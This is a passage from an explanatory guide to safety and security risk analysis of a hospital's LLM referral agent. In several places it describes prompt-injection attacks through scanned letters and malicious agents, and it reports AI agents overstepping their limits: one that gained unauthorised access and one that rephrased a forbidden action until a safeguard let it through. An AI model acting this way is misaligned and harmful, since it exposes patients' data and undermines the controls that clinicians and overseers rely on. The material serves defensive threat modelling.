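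OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend". If that is right, no person intended the unauthorised access, and the cause was accidental, even though the agent, in the acting prime minister's words, "scaled the fence". The classification depends on what people intended, so a hospital can choose its countermeasures without settling whether a model can intend anything. Calling the cause accidental doesn't excuse OpenAI, since it chose the agent's task and tools.

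The case does suggest a reason to add a third category, for agents that break rules without anyone telling them to. Most accidental causes don't change in response to a barrier. A mistyped address stays the same when the gateway refuses the letter, but an agent may try something else. Bellay and colleagues describe one that rephrased a forbidden action until it got through. The referral agent, unable to send a letter without approval, might copy the text into the comments field of the booking form. A failure rate measured in ordinary use would be a poor guide to this behaviour, and asking who stands to gain wouldn't help either.

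A third category is still probably unnecessary, because a cause either depends on somebody's intent or it doesn't. A third could also leave nobody responsible for these causes if the safety and security teams each assumed the other was handling them. It would be simpler to list them as accidental, note that the agent may work around controls, and have both teams review them. The security team can then test the barriers as it would against a human attacker. The hospital should also list other organisations' agents, because one could reach its website just as OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal.

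### Who could cause it, and through which input

The team already knows that UCA-3, a letter containing parts of the record that the specialist doesn't need, can happen by accident. To find its adversarial causes, the team asks who could cause it deliberately and which of the agent's inputs that person can influence. STPA-Sec, a version of STPA that covers attacks, includes such causes in its loss scenarios.

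| Person | Input they can influence | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who writes to the hospital | Scanned letters in the record | Include text telling the agent to add more of the patient's history |
| A member of staff | The task | Ask for a fuller letter than the referral needs |
| Someone at the specialist's clinic | Replies to a booking request | Demand more detail before offering an appointment |
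| Someone with a clinician's password | The task and the approval | Start and approve a referral in her name |
| Someone who manages the agent | Its standing instructions | Remove the instruction to leave out psychiatric notes |

Most of these people gain little from UCA-3 unless they can also read the letter. An employee of the clinic can read it, but a stranger who writes to the hospital can't, because the letter goes to the specialist.

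So the team should ask how a stranger could get the referral letter. The agent could call `send_referral` when the address belongs to someone other than the specialist the clinician chose, an unsafe control action that was missing from the team's list. The clinician sees the recipient's name before she approves the letter, but not the address, so she wouldn't notice if the address had been changed. This action also has accidental causes, including the clerk's typing error, but the team found it only by thinking about an attacker.

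### STRIDE and attack trees

The table of people and inputs includes only what the team thinks of, so it may have gaps. Security engineers use checklists to make gaps less likely. STRIDE is a common one, named after the initials of six types of threat. The examples are invented for the referral agent.

| Threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger logs in as the clinician |
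| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone alters a scanned letter |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | A doctor deletes the log of her search for a neighbour |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people not entitled to it | Psychiatric notes reach an outsider |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unusable | Someone floods the agent with requests, and urgent referrals wait |
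| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A receptionist gets the agent to open records that her own login can't |

Repudiation is the opposite of LINDDUN's "non-repudiation", where the threat is that people can't deny what they did.

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a healthcare agent modelled on openCHA, an open-source system that answers health questions using patients' data. They drew a diagram with 5 outside parties, 33 data flows, 7 processes and 4 data stores, and divided it into 8 trust zones. They then checked which of STRIDE's six threats applied to each type of element. The paper gives the full results for only one element of each type.

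Prompt injection appeared in two places, on the way from the user to the web application and inside the model. Filters can block some of it before it reaches the application, and further training can make the model resist it. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that security staff usually handle filters while data scientists handle models, and the two teams often work independently.

The method has a weakness when the system contains an agent. It assumes that the parts within a zone can trust each other, so analysts generally don't examine them directly. In this diagram, the agent's planner and executor are in the same zone. If injected text affects the plan, the method gives analysts little reason to examine how the plan passes from planner to executor. They would still examine the later calls to patient records and outside tools, because those are in other zones.

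The analysis also assumes that the model's outputs are trustworthy and excludes hallucination. That is reasonable for a study of attacks, but a hospital that relied on it alone would overlook the risk that the agent invents a diagnosis when no one has attacked it.

STRIDE produces a list of separate threats, but an attacker may need to combine several. An attack tree shows these combinations, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to achieve it branching below. The branches are joined with AND and OR, as in a fault tree. Here is a small attack tree for the referral agent.

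**Goal: someone not entitled to it reads a patient's psychiatric history in a referral letter**

- The letter contains the history (AND)
  - a scanned letter tells the agent to include it, OR
  - a member of staff asks for it, OR
  - the agent includes it without prompting
- The person can read the letter
  - they work at the clinic, OR
  - they have changed the clinic's address in the directory, OR
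  - they have broken into the clinic's mailbox

Combining the three ways to get the history into the letter with the three ways to read it gives nine paths. Protecting the directory blocks three of them, but keeping the history out of every letter blocks all nine. In three of the nine, the agent includes the history by accident and the attacker only has to get hold of the letter. A hospital that lists accidents and attacks in separate documents could easily miss those three paths.

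Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, built attack trees from their earlier list of threats. They considered three attacker goals (interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access), but the paper works out only the first. They record each attack with its preconditions and final impact. For example, to corrupt a model through its training data, an attacker needs access to that data, a model that is still being retrained, and weak filtering, so removing any one of these stops the attack.

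Writing down the preconditions also shows where one fix would stop several attacks. For example, prompt injection through an outside source and poisoning a medical knowledge base both depend on the system accepting outside material without checking it.

Some of the four risks derived from the tree can arise without an attacker. For example, poor separation between sessions could let information from one patient's session affect another patient's care, so a team using the tree should list accidental causes as well as attacks. Each path also has a feasibility score, but experts have yet to check the method or its results.

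*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) includes defences in its attack trees, attaching each one to the step it makes harder. In a simplified tree for leaking health records, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting messages, and then injects a prompt. A hospital with a referral agent would need to adapt this tree, because an attacker who posts a letter to the hospital is neither a user nor an interceptor.

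### Keeping what to protect apart from how someone attacks it

Stappen, Turan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* that popular lists of AI threats mix methods of attack, such as "prompt injection", with consequences, such as "sensitive information disclosure". This makes it hard for engineers to check that they have covered everything worth protecting or every way of attacking it. The team, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, proposes AgentHeLLM, a framework for in-car assistants that separates methods from consequences.

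The first part lists what attackers could damage, which security engineers call assets. Stappen and colleagues define these as things people value, not as parts of the software. Drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they name seven for the car's users:

- life and bodily health
- mental and emotional well-being
- privacy and personal data
- knowledge, thought and belief
- material and economic resources
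- reputation and dignity
- social relationships and trust

In one of their examples, the assistant tells a driver about a psychiatrist appointment while colleagues are in the car. They file this under reputation and dignity, which an analyst might not think of when working from a list headed only "privacy".

They also consider other possible victims, such as the user's contacts, other road users and the manufacturer. All this closely resembles the STPA step of deriving losses from what stakeholders value. A hospital that has already listed its losses can therefore reuse them here and check them against the seven headings for gaps.

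The second part describes how an attack reaches those assets. It represents the system as a network of actors, such as people and agents, and data sources, such as mailboxes and memory. A poison path is the route harmful content takes to its victim, and a trigger path is whatever makes the victim read it. Stappen and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a malicious email could sit in someone's inbox until an ordinary question led the assistant to retrieve it.

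The referral agent could have the same problem. A stranger's letter goes into a patient's record in March, and the agent reads the letter in June when a clinician starts a referral. The clinician triggers the attack, but the cause is still adversarial because nothing would have happened without the stranger's intent. An investigator who looked only at the June log would see an honest clinician doing her job, so the hospital needs to record where each document came from and when it arrived.

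Stappen and colleagues have released a tool that searches such a network for attack paths. It treats every connection as equally easy to exploit, and they have not yet tested the approach on production systems. The paper describes how the tool handles agents that check an inbox automatically, but later lists those agents as outside its scope. A hospital with such an agent should work out the attack paths through the inbox by hand.

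### How often attacks succeed

Attacks can also arrive in messages from other organisations' agents. Stappen and colleagues note that a common protocol for communication between agents verifies who sent a message but not whether its contents are safe. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested what happens when the other agent is malicious. An assistant with access to a user's emails, finances and medical history arranged travel, insurance or a house purchase with a service provider's agent. Over several turns, that agent asked for private information, giving plausible reasons, or tried to get the assistant to act against the user's wishes.

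The benchmark has 12 invented users, 611 attacks on privacy and 253 on security, such as cancelling the user's appointments or selling unwanted extras. These are the results for travel planning:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Task completed during privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
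| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Every model gave away private data more often than it fell for a security attack. Claude Sonnet 4.0 resisted almost all the security attacks but revealed private data in more than half of the privacy attacks. A hospital that tested only whether an agent refuses forbidden actions could badly underestimate how often it reveals private data.

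Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The table supports this only loosely, since Sonnet completed about as much of the task as GPT-5 but had a leakage rate over a third lower.

Health data leaked most where it seemed relevant. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, attacks on health data succeeded 96.2% of the time in insurance and 50.0% (±28 percentage points) in house buying. Almost any health question can sound relevant to a referral, so the insurance result is probably the closer comparison for a hospital. Instructions to protect privacy reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate only from 67.2% to 43.5%.

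GPT-5 was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the privacy attacks instead, GPT-5's rate fell to 81.6%, and the five other rechecked rates changed by less than five points.

The users and their data were invented, no person reviewed the assistant's messages, and newer models have replaced all seven that were tested. The rates also don't separate the effect of malice from the effect of an assistant's tendency to share too much with anyone. An honest booking clerk who asked the same questions might get many of the same answers, and her questions would be an accidental cause.

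Wang and colleagues studied attacks on data agents by outsiders, who supply data that the agent later reads, and by insiders, who type requests. They developed 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 versions of each, making 350 attacks. They tested these on four open-source agents and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent, though BigQuery's agent could run only 275 of them. Including extra runs to compare models, they ran 3,075 tests.

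No system blocked every attack. Databricks came closest to blocking all attempts to make the agent break its rules or reveal protected data. Five of the six techniques never worked against it, and the sixth worked once in 25 attempts. But both commercial agents, Databricks and BigQuery, were easy to mislead. When someone planted a document that contradicted other information the agent could see, Databricks gave an answer close to the attacker's in 80% of tests, and BigQuery did so in 84% or 88%, depending on the technique.

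This weakness can also cause errors without an attacker. If the hospital's records software has a clinic's new address and an old policy document has the previous one, an agent with the same bias may use the old address. A rule about which source takes priority would help in both cases.

Some of the attacks used only permitted requests. In one example, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions and then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second total from the first reveals what that person paid. Attacks that combined several answers like this worked in 8% to 44% of tests on the open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. A gateway that checks each call separately would probably let such requests through.

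Other attacks only delayed the agent. One open-source agent, LAMBDA, stopped responding for 30 minutes after it accepted an enormous database query. A similar delay in the referral agent would hold up urgent letters, which could lead to H-1 (a patient without a correct referral in time).

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that an agent is secure. The open-source agent DataInterpreter resisted most attacks mainly because it often failed to connect to the database. Testers should therefore check that an agent can do its normal work before they treat its resistance to attack as evidence of security.

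Changing the model can protect an agent against some attacks while making it more vulnerable to others. Wang and colleagues ran the open-source agent DB-GPT with four different models. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.2 reduced the success rate of planted program code from 68% to 16%, but raised that of planted database queries from 24% to 48%. Each figure comes from only 25 tests, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. A hospital that switches models after a failed security test should repeat all the attacks, including those that the old model resisted.

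## Combining the safety and security analyses

The example referral agent's hazards have both accidental and adversarial causes, and in most hospitals different teams handle each kind. The teams can keep separate analyses and compare them at set points, pass the results of one analysis to the other team, or do a single analysis that starts from one list of losses and hazards.

### Three ways to organise the work

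Separate analyses fit the way most organisations already work. Wolf and Serpanos (2019), in *Safe and Secure Cyber-Physical and IoT Systems*, note that very different groups have traditionally handled safety and security. If the groups stay apart, the Clinical Safety Officer keeps the hazard log, the security team keeps its list of threats, and neither has to learn the other's methods. They might compare results once both have listed their hazards, again before the hospital approves the design, and after each change.

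When safety and security are analyzed separately, problems are found late. Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach*, a book chapter on engineering practice, describes disjointed safety and security work as inefficient and a cause of significant rework. Some problems may also fall outside both analyses. Wolf and Serpanos define security as the integrity and confidentiality of information, and safety in terms of the release of energy. A three-week delay in delivering an accurate, confidential referral fits neither definition.

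Passing results from one team to the other takes less work than fully merging the two analyses. A white paper from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, argues that security engineers need information that safety assessments normally contain, such as which events would be catastrophic and what could trigger them. In the hospital, the safety team knows that omitting a blood thinner from the medication list can kill a patient. Without that information, the security team might concentrate on protecting the psychiatric notes and barely protect the medication list.

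Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting*, go further and call the security of computer-controlled physical systems "first and foremost a safety problem". They object that engineers usually defend against threats without considering what the system is for, and often too late.

But the team that goes second has to wait, and it inherits any gaps in the first team's work. If the safety assessment lists only injuries, it doesn't help the security team with privacy. The security team should also share its findings with the safety team, because a flaw found by thinking about an attacker, such as the unchecked clinic address, can cause accidents too.

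A single analysis avoids the handovers. Packt describes extending existing methods so that a HARA includes hazards from malicious events and an FMEA includes malicious causes. Because everyone works on the same diagram, they should also notice conflicts between safety and security earlier.

Combining the safety and security analyses takes more people and more time. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018) warn in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* that keeping safety and security from harming each other might require a large and rigorous effort during development. A hospital that adds attacks to an STPA will have more scenarios to write.

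### How IEC TR 63069 coordinates the two disciplines

IEC TR 63069 (2019), a technical report on industrial automation, keeps the two analyses separate, with safety engineers following IEC 61508 and security engineers following IEC 62443. It also describes how the two groups should coordinate.

Its main idea is a "security environment", an area in which the necessary security countermeasures are in place and effective. Security engineers protect the safety functions inside it, so safety engineers can assume the countermeasures work when they evaluate those functions. Neither side should weaken the other's measures, and they have to resolve conflicting requirements together.

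This spares safety engineers from having to think like attackers, but it depends heavily on the assumption. Ladkin (2016), in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, had already argued that safety functions can be perfect and uncompromised and still fail to contain the risk from an intruder. For example, if someone used a clinician's stolen password to approve a harmful letter from the referral agent, the gateway would find the approval and send the letter, as it was designed to do.

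An LLM agent also makes it hard to say where the security environment ends. A prompt injection can arrive in a scanned letter that the agent is supposed to read, and no filter reliably removes every injected instruction. A hospital isn't bound by this report but could adopt its rule that neither discipline may weaken the other's measures. The safety team should list every security countermeasure it relies on, and the security team should confirm in writing that each one exists and how it could fail.

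### STPA-Sec, step by step

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed STPA-Sec for teams of security, operations and domain experts. Young and Leveson begin with the vulnerable state that an attacker exploits and ask how the wider system allowed it to arise, whereas security analysts often begin with the attacker and ask which barrier would stop the attack.

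Three of its four steps are the same as in ordinary STPA. The referral team can follow them using UCA-5, in which the agent sends a letter before the clinician approves the final text.

1. The team lists losses and hazards. The existing lists already cover injury and disclosure, so they need no separate security version. STPA-Sec, like STPA-Priv, sometimes calls a hazard a vulnerability, but the team can keep "hazard".
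2. The team draws the control structure. The same diagram of clinician, agent and gateway serves both disciplines.
3. The team looks for unsafe control actions. UCA-5 is unsafe whether or not anyone intended it, so its wording stays the same.
4. The team works out why each action might happen, and here it adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones.

In an accidental scenario for UCA-5, the clinician approves a letter and the agent then rewrites a paragraph to tidy it up. The gateway sends the new text because it finds an approval stored under the patient's number. In an adversarial scenario, a scanned letter contains an instruction to add the patient's psychiatric history after approval, the agent follows it, and the gateway sends that version for the same reason.

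Both scenarios share a flaw, which is that the clinician's approval applies to the patient instead of the text. The team can therefore write one constraint for both, requiring the gateway to send only the exact text the clinician approved.

Later users of STPA-Sec have divided it by stage of development. In slides from INCOSE's 2021 symposium, a conceptual analysis first maps losses, hazards and constraints. An architectural analysis then assigns responsibilities, draws the control structure and examines the control actions. Finally, a design analysis covers the constraints on each controller and the causal scenarios. A hospital could do the conceptual analysis before it chooses a supplier, when it can still easily decide which records the agent will be able to read.

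### What STPA-SafeSec adds

A control structure shows what each controller does, but not which computer it runs on or who administers that computer. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) added this information so that analysts could connect a weakness in a particular component with a loss.

The team starts with losses and hazards and uses them to write safety and security constraints together. It then draws the usual control structure, which the method calls the control layer, and identifies the hazardous control actions.

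Next, the team draws a component layer, which shows the machines, programs and network connections that carry out each part of the control structure. The referral agent's control structure shows the clinician's approval as a single arrow to the gateway, but the component layer might show a browser, a hospital web server, a database of approvals and the connections between them. The team asks how each of these could lose, delay, alter or forge the approval, through a fault or because someone interferes.

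Finally, the team traces scenarios from the components up to the losses. These scenarios show which parts need detailed security testing and which countermeasures would help most. The hospital might discover, for example, that its approvals database and its directory of clinic addresses, which the control structure shows as separate protections, are on the same server. Anyone with that server's administrator password could change an address and forge the approval for the letter.

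Friedberg and colleagues applied the method to an electricity grid, where commands and measurements have to be correct and on time. A hospital also has to keep unauthorized people from reading its messages. *Data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* adapts STPA-Sec to systems that need this confidentiality by having analysts follow the data, and reports that this finds more information-related problems. The approach suits an agent that mostly moves information, though a team that has already used LINDDUN will have done some of this work.

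### Adding attacks to older methods

SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment) combines HARA, the hazard analysis carmakers use, with STRIDE, a checklist of six types of security threat. Engineers use STRIDE to find threats, then rate each one by the resources and know-how an attack would require and the severity of its result. Threats that could endanger life also go into the HARA. A hospital would need to change this rule, because a leaked psychiatric history might not count as a threat to life and would then be left out of the HARA.

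FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis) adds attacks to FMEA. For each component, the team records how it could fail and why, then how someone could misuse it, which weakness would make that possible, and who might do it. The team lists the effects of failures and attacks in the same column. FMVEA probably shares FMEA's difficulty in identifying harm that comes from a combination of individually harmless steps.

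Combined attack and fault trees put accidental failures and deliberate attacks under one unwanted outcome. An analyst draws a fault tree and, wherever someone could cause an event on purpose, adds an attack tree below that event. This shows combinations that neither tree would show alone, such as an attack that succeeds only when a safeguard isn't working.

Multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that a safeguard is out of order can greatly underestimate the risk, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. Suppose a safeguard is out of order on 1 day in 100, independently of other days. An accident on a random day has a 1% chance of happening while the safeguard is out of order, but an attacker who can try every day for a year without getting caught has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%, of finding it out of order at least once.

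### Do accidents and attacks exploit the same flaws?

The case for a single analysis rests largely on the claim that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) make this claim in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, adding that the primary difference is malicious intent and that fixing a flaw may prevent both. They work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where they also tried out STPA-Sec in a wargame.

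The approval stored under the patient's number fits this claim well, and so does part of the Stuxnet case. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, made them spin too fast while the operators' displays showed normal readings. A mechanical limit on their speed would have helped against both the malware and a faulty sensor. But Stuxnet also sometimes slowed the centrifuges sharply, which a limit on maximum speed would not have prevented. Engineers who considered only accidents when choosing the limit could easily have left the attacker another way to attack.

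*SAFE and Secure* makes the argument more systematically. Its hazard analysis method separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, and uses the same set of effects for faults and attacks. A test result that reaches the agent late or altered has the same effect on the letter whether the network or an intruder is responsible. The method works less well for eavesdropping, because someone who copies a letter in transit needn't cause an error in any component.

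The same flaw may also need different fixes for accidents and attacks. Suppose a letter can change on its way to the specialist without anyone noticing. A checksum, a short number calculated from the text, will catch almost any accidental change because the number will no longer match. But an attacker can change the text and calculate a new checksum. To detect that, the hospital needs a digital signature, which the attacker can't forge without the secret key.

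The signature catches accidental changes too, but the stronger measure is not always the best choice because it can also cause accidents. If the hospital forgets to renew a certificate, the specialist's software may reject every letter, including the urgent ones.

Safety and security practices can conflict, as Wolf and Serpanos note. When a supplier releases a model that resists prompt injection better, the security team will want to install it immediately, while the safety team will want to test it on old referrals first. Fixing a flaw doesn't settle this kind of disagreement, because each team is right about the risk it is considering.

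Some flaws also rarely cause accidents. Walsh and colleagues list several kinds of attack that AI is open to and traditional systems are not, including malicious prompts, poisoned training data and adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to make a model misclassify images. A working adversarial patch is unlikely to arise by chance, so a safety team could study years of incidents without learning that its image software has this weakness.

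The claim therefore seems mostly right about unsafe actions and the constraints that forbid them, but less reliable about causes and remedies. If so, the teams should share the first three steps of STPA and work separately on part of the fourth.

### Whether a shared analysis goes deep enough

Specialists may still object that a joint analysis will be shallow. A clinician can't judge whether someone could forge an approval, and a penetration tester (someone authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) may not know that steroids can trigger mania. If both attend every meeting, each spends hours listening to the other's subject. The control structure also leaves out details security engineers need, such as software versions and login permissions.

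Young and Leveson offer a partial answer by describing STPA-Sec as supplementing traditional security approaches. STPA-SafeSec addresses the missing detail by using the shared analysis to choose which components to examine more closely. A penetration tester who knows that the approvals database can lead to three hazards has a better reason to start there than a general checklist would give.

The hospital can also save time by holding joint meetings only for the steps that need everyone. The whole team meets to agree on the losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe actions. The clinicians and the security engineers then write scenarios separately, using the same numbering, and meet again to compare causes and agree on constraints. They should write down each cause before deciding whether it depends on intent, so that neither group leaves a hard-to-classify cause to the other.

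This doesn't fully answer the objection. A security engineer who has helped draw the diagram may come to see the system as its designers do and miss an attack that uses something the diagram omits. A sensible precaution would be to include at least one tester who hasn't seen the diagram. There seems to be no published comparison of joint and separate analyses of the same LLM agent, so the choice depends on argument and on experience with other systems.

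### A filter that delays an urgent referral

Suppose the hospital's privacy team adds a filter to the referral agent's gateway. The filter searches each approved letter for sensitive data that the specialist may not need, such as psychiatric history, and holds any letter it flags until the privacy office has reviewed it. This should reduce H-2, the hazard that someone can read patient data they are not entitled to see.

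On a Friday afternoon, a clinician refers a patient with suspected giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness within days. The usual treatment is high-dose steroids, which can trigger mania, so the referral letter appropriately mentions that the patient has bipolar disorder. The filter flags the bipolar diagnosis, and the gateway holds the letter. The privacy office is closed until Monday, and the clinician's screen shows only "approved".

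The privacy team has given the gateway a new command. It could already pass a letter on or refuse it, and now it can also hold one. The team therefore has to return to step three and consider the four types of unsafe control action for "hold". Not holding a letter that contains too much leads to H-2. A hold continues over time, so the fourth type applies too:

**UCA-6: The gateway keeps holding an approved letter for longer than the patient's condition allows (H-1).**

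If the analyses had been separate, the safety team might have finished its table months before the filter existed, and nobody would have had a reason to reopen it. The team should return to step three whenever a countermeasure adds a command or changes who can give one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gateway handles 1,000 letters a week and 20 of them contain too much information. If the filter catches 90% of those 20 but also flags 5% of the others, it will flag 18 letters correctly and 49 wrongly, so nearly three quarters of its alarms will be false. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged letters is urgent, the gateway will delay about five urgent referrals each week.

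| Way to resolve the conflict | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let urgent letters skip the filter | Urgent letters leave at once | Urgent letters can contain anything, and people may mark routine letters urgent |
| Remove the flagged passages and send the rest | Letters leave quickly with less sensitive data | The specialist prescribes steroids without knowing about the bipolar disorder |
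| Show the clinician the flagged passages before she approves | She can keep what the specialist needs and delete the rest in seconds | After many false alarms, she stops reading them |
| Set a time limit on each hold and alert someone on call | Nobody forgets a letter over the weekend | The hospital has to staff the role and decide what happens if nobody answers |
| Stop the agent from reading psychiatric notes unless the clinician allows it for that referral | Fewer letters contain too much in the first place | The clinician forgets to allow it when the history matters |

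If urgent letters skip the filter, which looks like the simplest option, the clinician should set the urgency herself, through a channel that the agent can't write to. If the agent decides which letters are urgent, an instruction planted in a scanned letter could tell it to add the patient's whole history and mark the letter urgent. A measure meant to prevent delay would then give an attacker a way around the filter.

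It is probably best to start by limiting what this agent reads, so the filter has less to catch. The clinician can then deal with any flagged passages before approving the letter, while she still has the patient in mind. Holds would remain only for letters with flagged passages she hasn't resolved, with a time limit based on the patient's condition.

Someone must still decide what happens if nobody answers before the limit expires. Sending the letter risks a disclosure that the hospital can't undo, and holding it risks the patient's sight. Most people would presumably send the letter for a suspected case of giant cell arteritis but hold it for a routine knee referral. Hospital management should make that choice in advance, with advice from the Clinical Safety Officer and the data protection officer, instead of leaving it to whoever configures the filter.

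### One entry for both disciplines

The team can record the result in a single entry that both disciplines use.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: A patient who needs a specialist has no correct referral in the time their condition allows |
| Unsafe control action | UCA-6: The gateway keeps holding an approved letter for longer than the patient's condition allows |
| Accidental cause | The filter flags psychiatric history that the specialist needs, and the privacy office is closed |
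| Adversarial cause | Someone plants text in a scanned letter so that the agent adds sensitive details and the gateway holds the referral |
| Shared constraint | Before the time allowed for a held letter expires, a named person must decide whether to send it |
| Constraint for the accidental cause | Staff must test the filter on referrals that properly include psychiatric history, and repeat the test whenever the filter changes |
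| Constraint for the adversarial cause | Staff must be able to trace a flagged passage to the document it came from and stop the agent from reading that document again |

The shared constraint limits the delay from either cause, and the hospital can enforce it without knowing which cause is responsible. The hospital also needs both of the other constraints, because testing the filter on ordinary referrals does little against someone who can keep changing the planted text, and removing a suspicious document doesn't help a patient whose own diagnosis keeps triggering the filter.

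## Rating risks without a reliable failure rate

The team analysing the illustrative referral agent now has a long list of unsafe actions and can't fix them all at once, so it has to decide which to work on first. Someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The law often requires that decision. For example, whether a hospital must consult the data protection authority depends on how high the remaining risk is. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance.

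Engineers usually rate a risk by combining its severity with its probability. Clinicians can judge severity fairly well, since they know what a missing blood thinner can do to a surgical patient. The probability that an LLM agent will fail is much harder to judge.

### Why an agent's failure rate is hard to know

A manufacturer can run 1,000 pumps until they break and predict how long the next one will last, if customers use it the way it was tested. An agent's failure rate depends on what it reads, which keeps changing. If a GP practice starts sending letters three times as long, last year's test results may no longer apply. The supplier may also replace the model, and an attacker will choose the inputs most likely to make the agent fail.

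Errors also cluster. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, for example, most of the models got the same few questions wrong. Ten tests on easy letters therefore provide little evidence of how an agent will handle a difficult one.

LLM agents' results vary even on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions and with faults in the tools. Agents often failed a task they had completed on another run. Most coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability.

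The newest models broke safety rules much less often, and most violations were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues still left safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can have a good average.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose the team tests the agent on *n* referrals and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

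(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. When *n* is more than about 30, the result is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures in 50,000 referrals a year at that rate |
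|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

These are upper bounds, so the true number could be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug regulators' use of the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

The more familiar error bar, the average plus or minus about two standard errors, doesn't work here because it shrinks to zero when a model gets every question right, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point this out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. One method they recommend, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, gives almost the same upper bound as the rule of three.

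A small benchmark therefore can't show that severe violations are rare. If an agent completed all 26 of the customer service tasks without one, its true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 11%.

The calculation assumes that the test referrals resemble the real ones, that the agent stays the same and that the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers catch only half of the letters that disclose too much, 300 trials with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%, instead of 1%.

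It also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the team gets its 3,000 trials by running 300 letters ten times each, and each letter either always works or always fails. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of perfectly correlated results counts as a single observation. The team then has only 300 independent trials, and the bound goes back up from 50 failures a year to 500.

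Runs on the same letter are usually partly correlated. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by a "design effect", which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of runs per letter and ρ measures how strongly the results for one letter are correlated, from 0 to 1. If *m* is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent trials and are consistent with up to roughly 275 failures a year.

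The team can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count each letter once, however many times the agent processes it. If the team can do 3,000 runs, it would usually learn more about the overall failure rate by using 3,000 different letters than by repeating fewer letters, though the agent may also make similar errors on letters from the same GP practice.

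### How multiplying scores can mislead

FMEA's risk priority number, the product of the scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, relies on the team's own estimate of how often a failure will occur. With invented scores, two failures of the referral agent might look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter omits a blood thinner before surgery | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
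| The letter misspells the GP's name | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 |

A team that worked only on failures scoring above 125 would correct the spelling and leave the patient at risk of bleeding to death.

The scores are ranks. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores to get a risk priority number makes no mathematical sense. On their occurrence scale, 5 meant once every six months and 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure scored 9 therefore happens about 50 times as often as one scored 5, but its higher score makes the risk priority number only 1.8 times as large.

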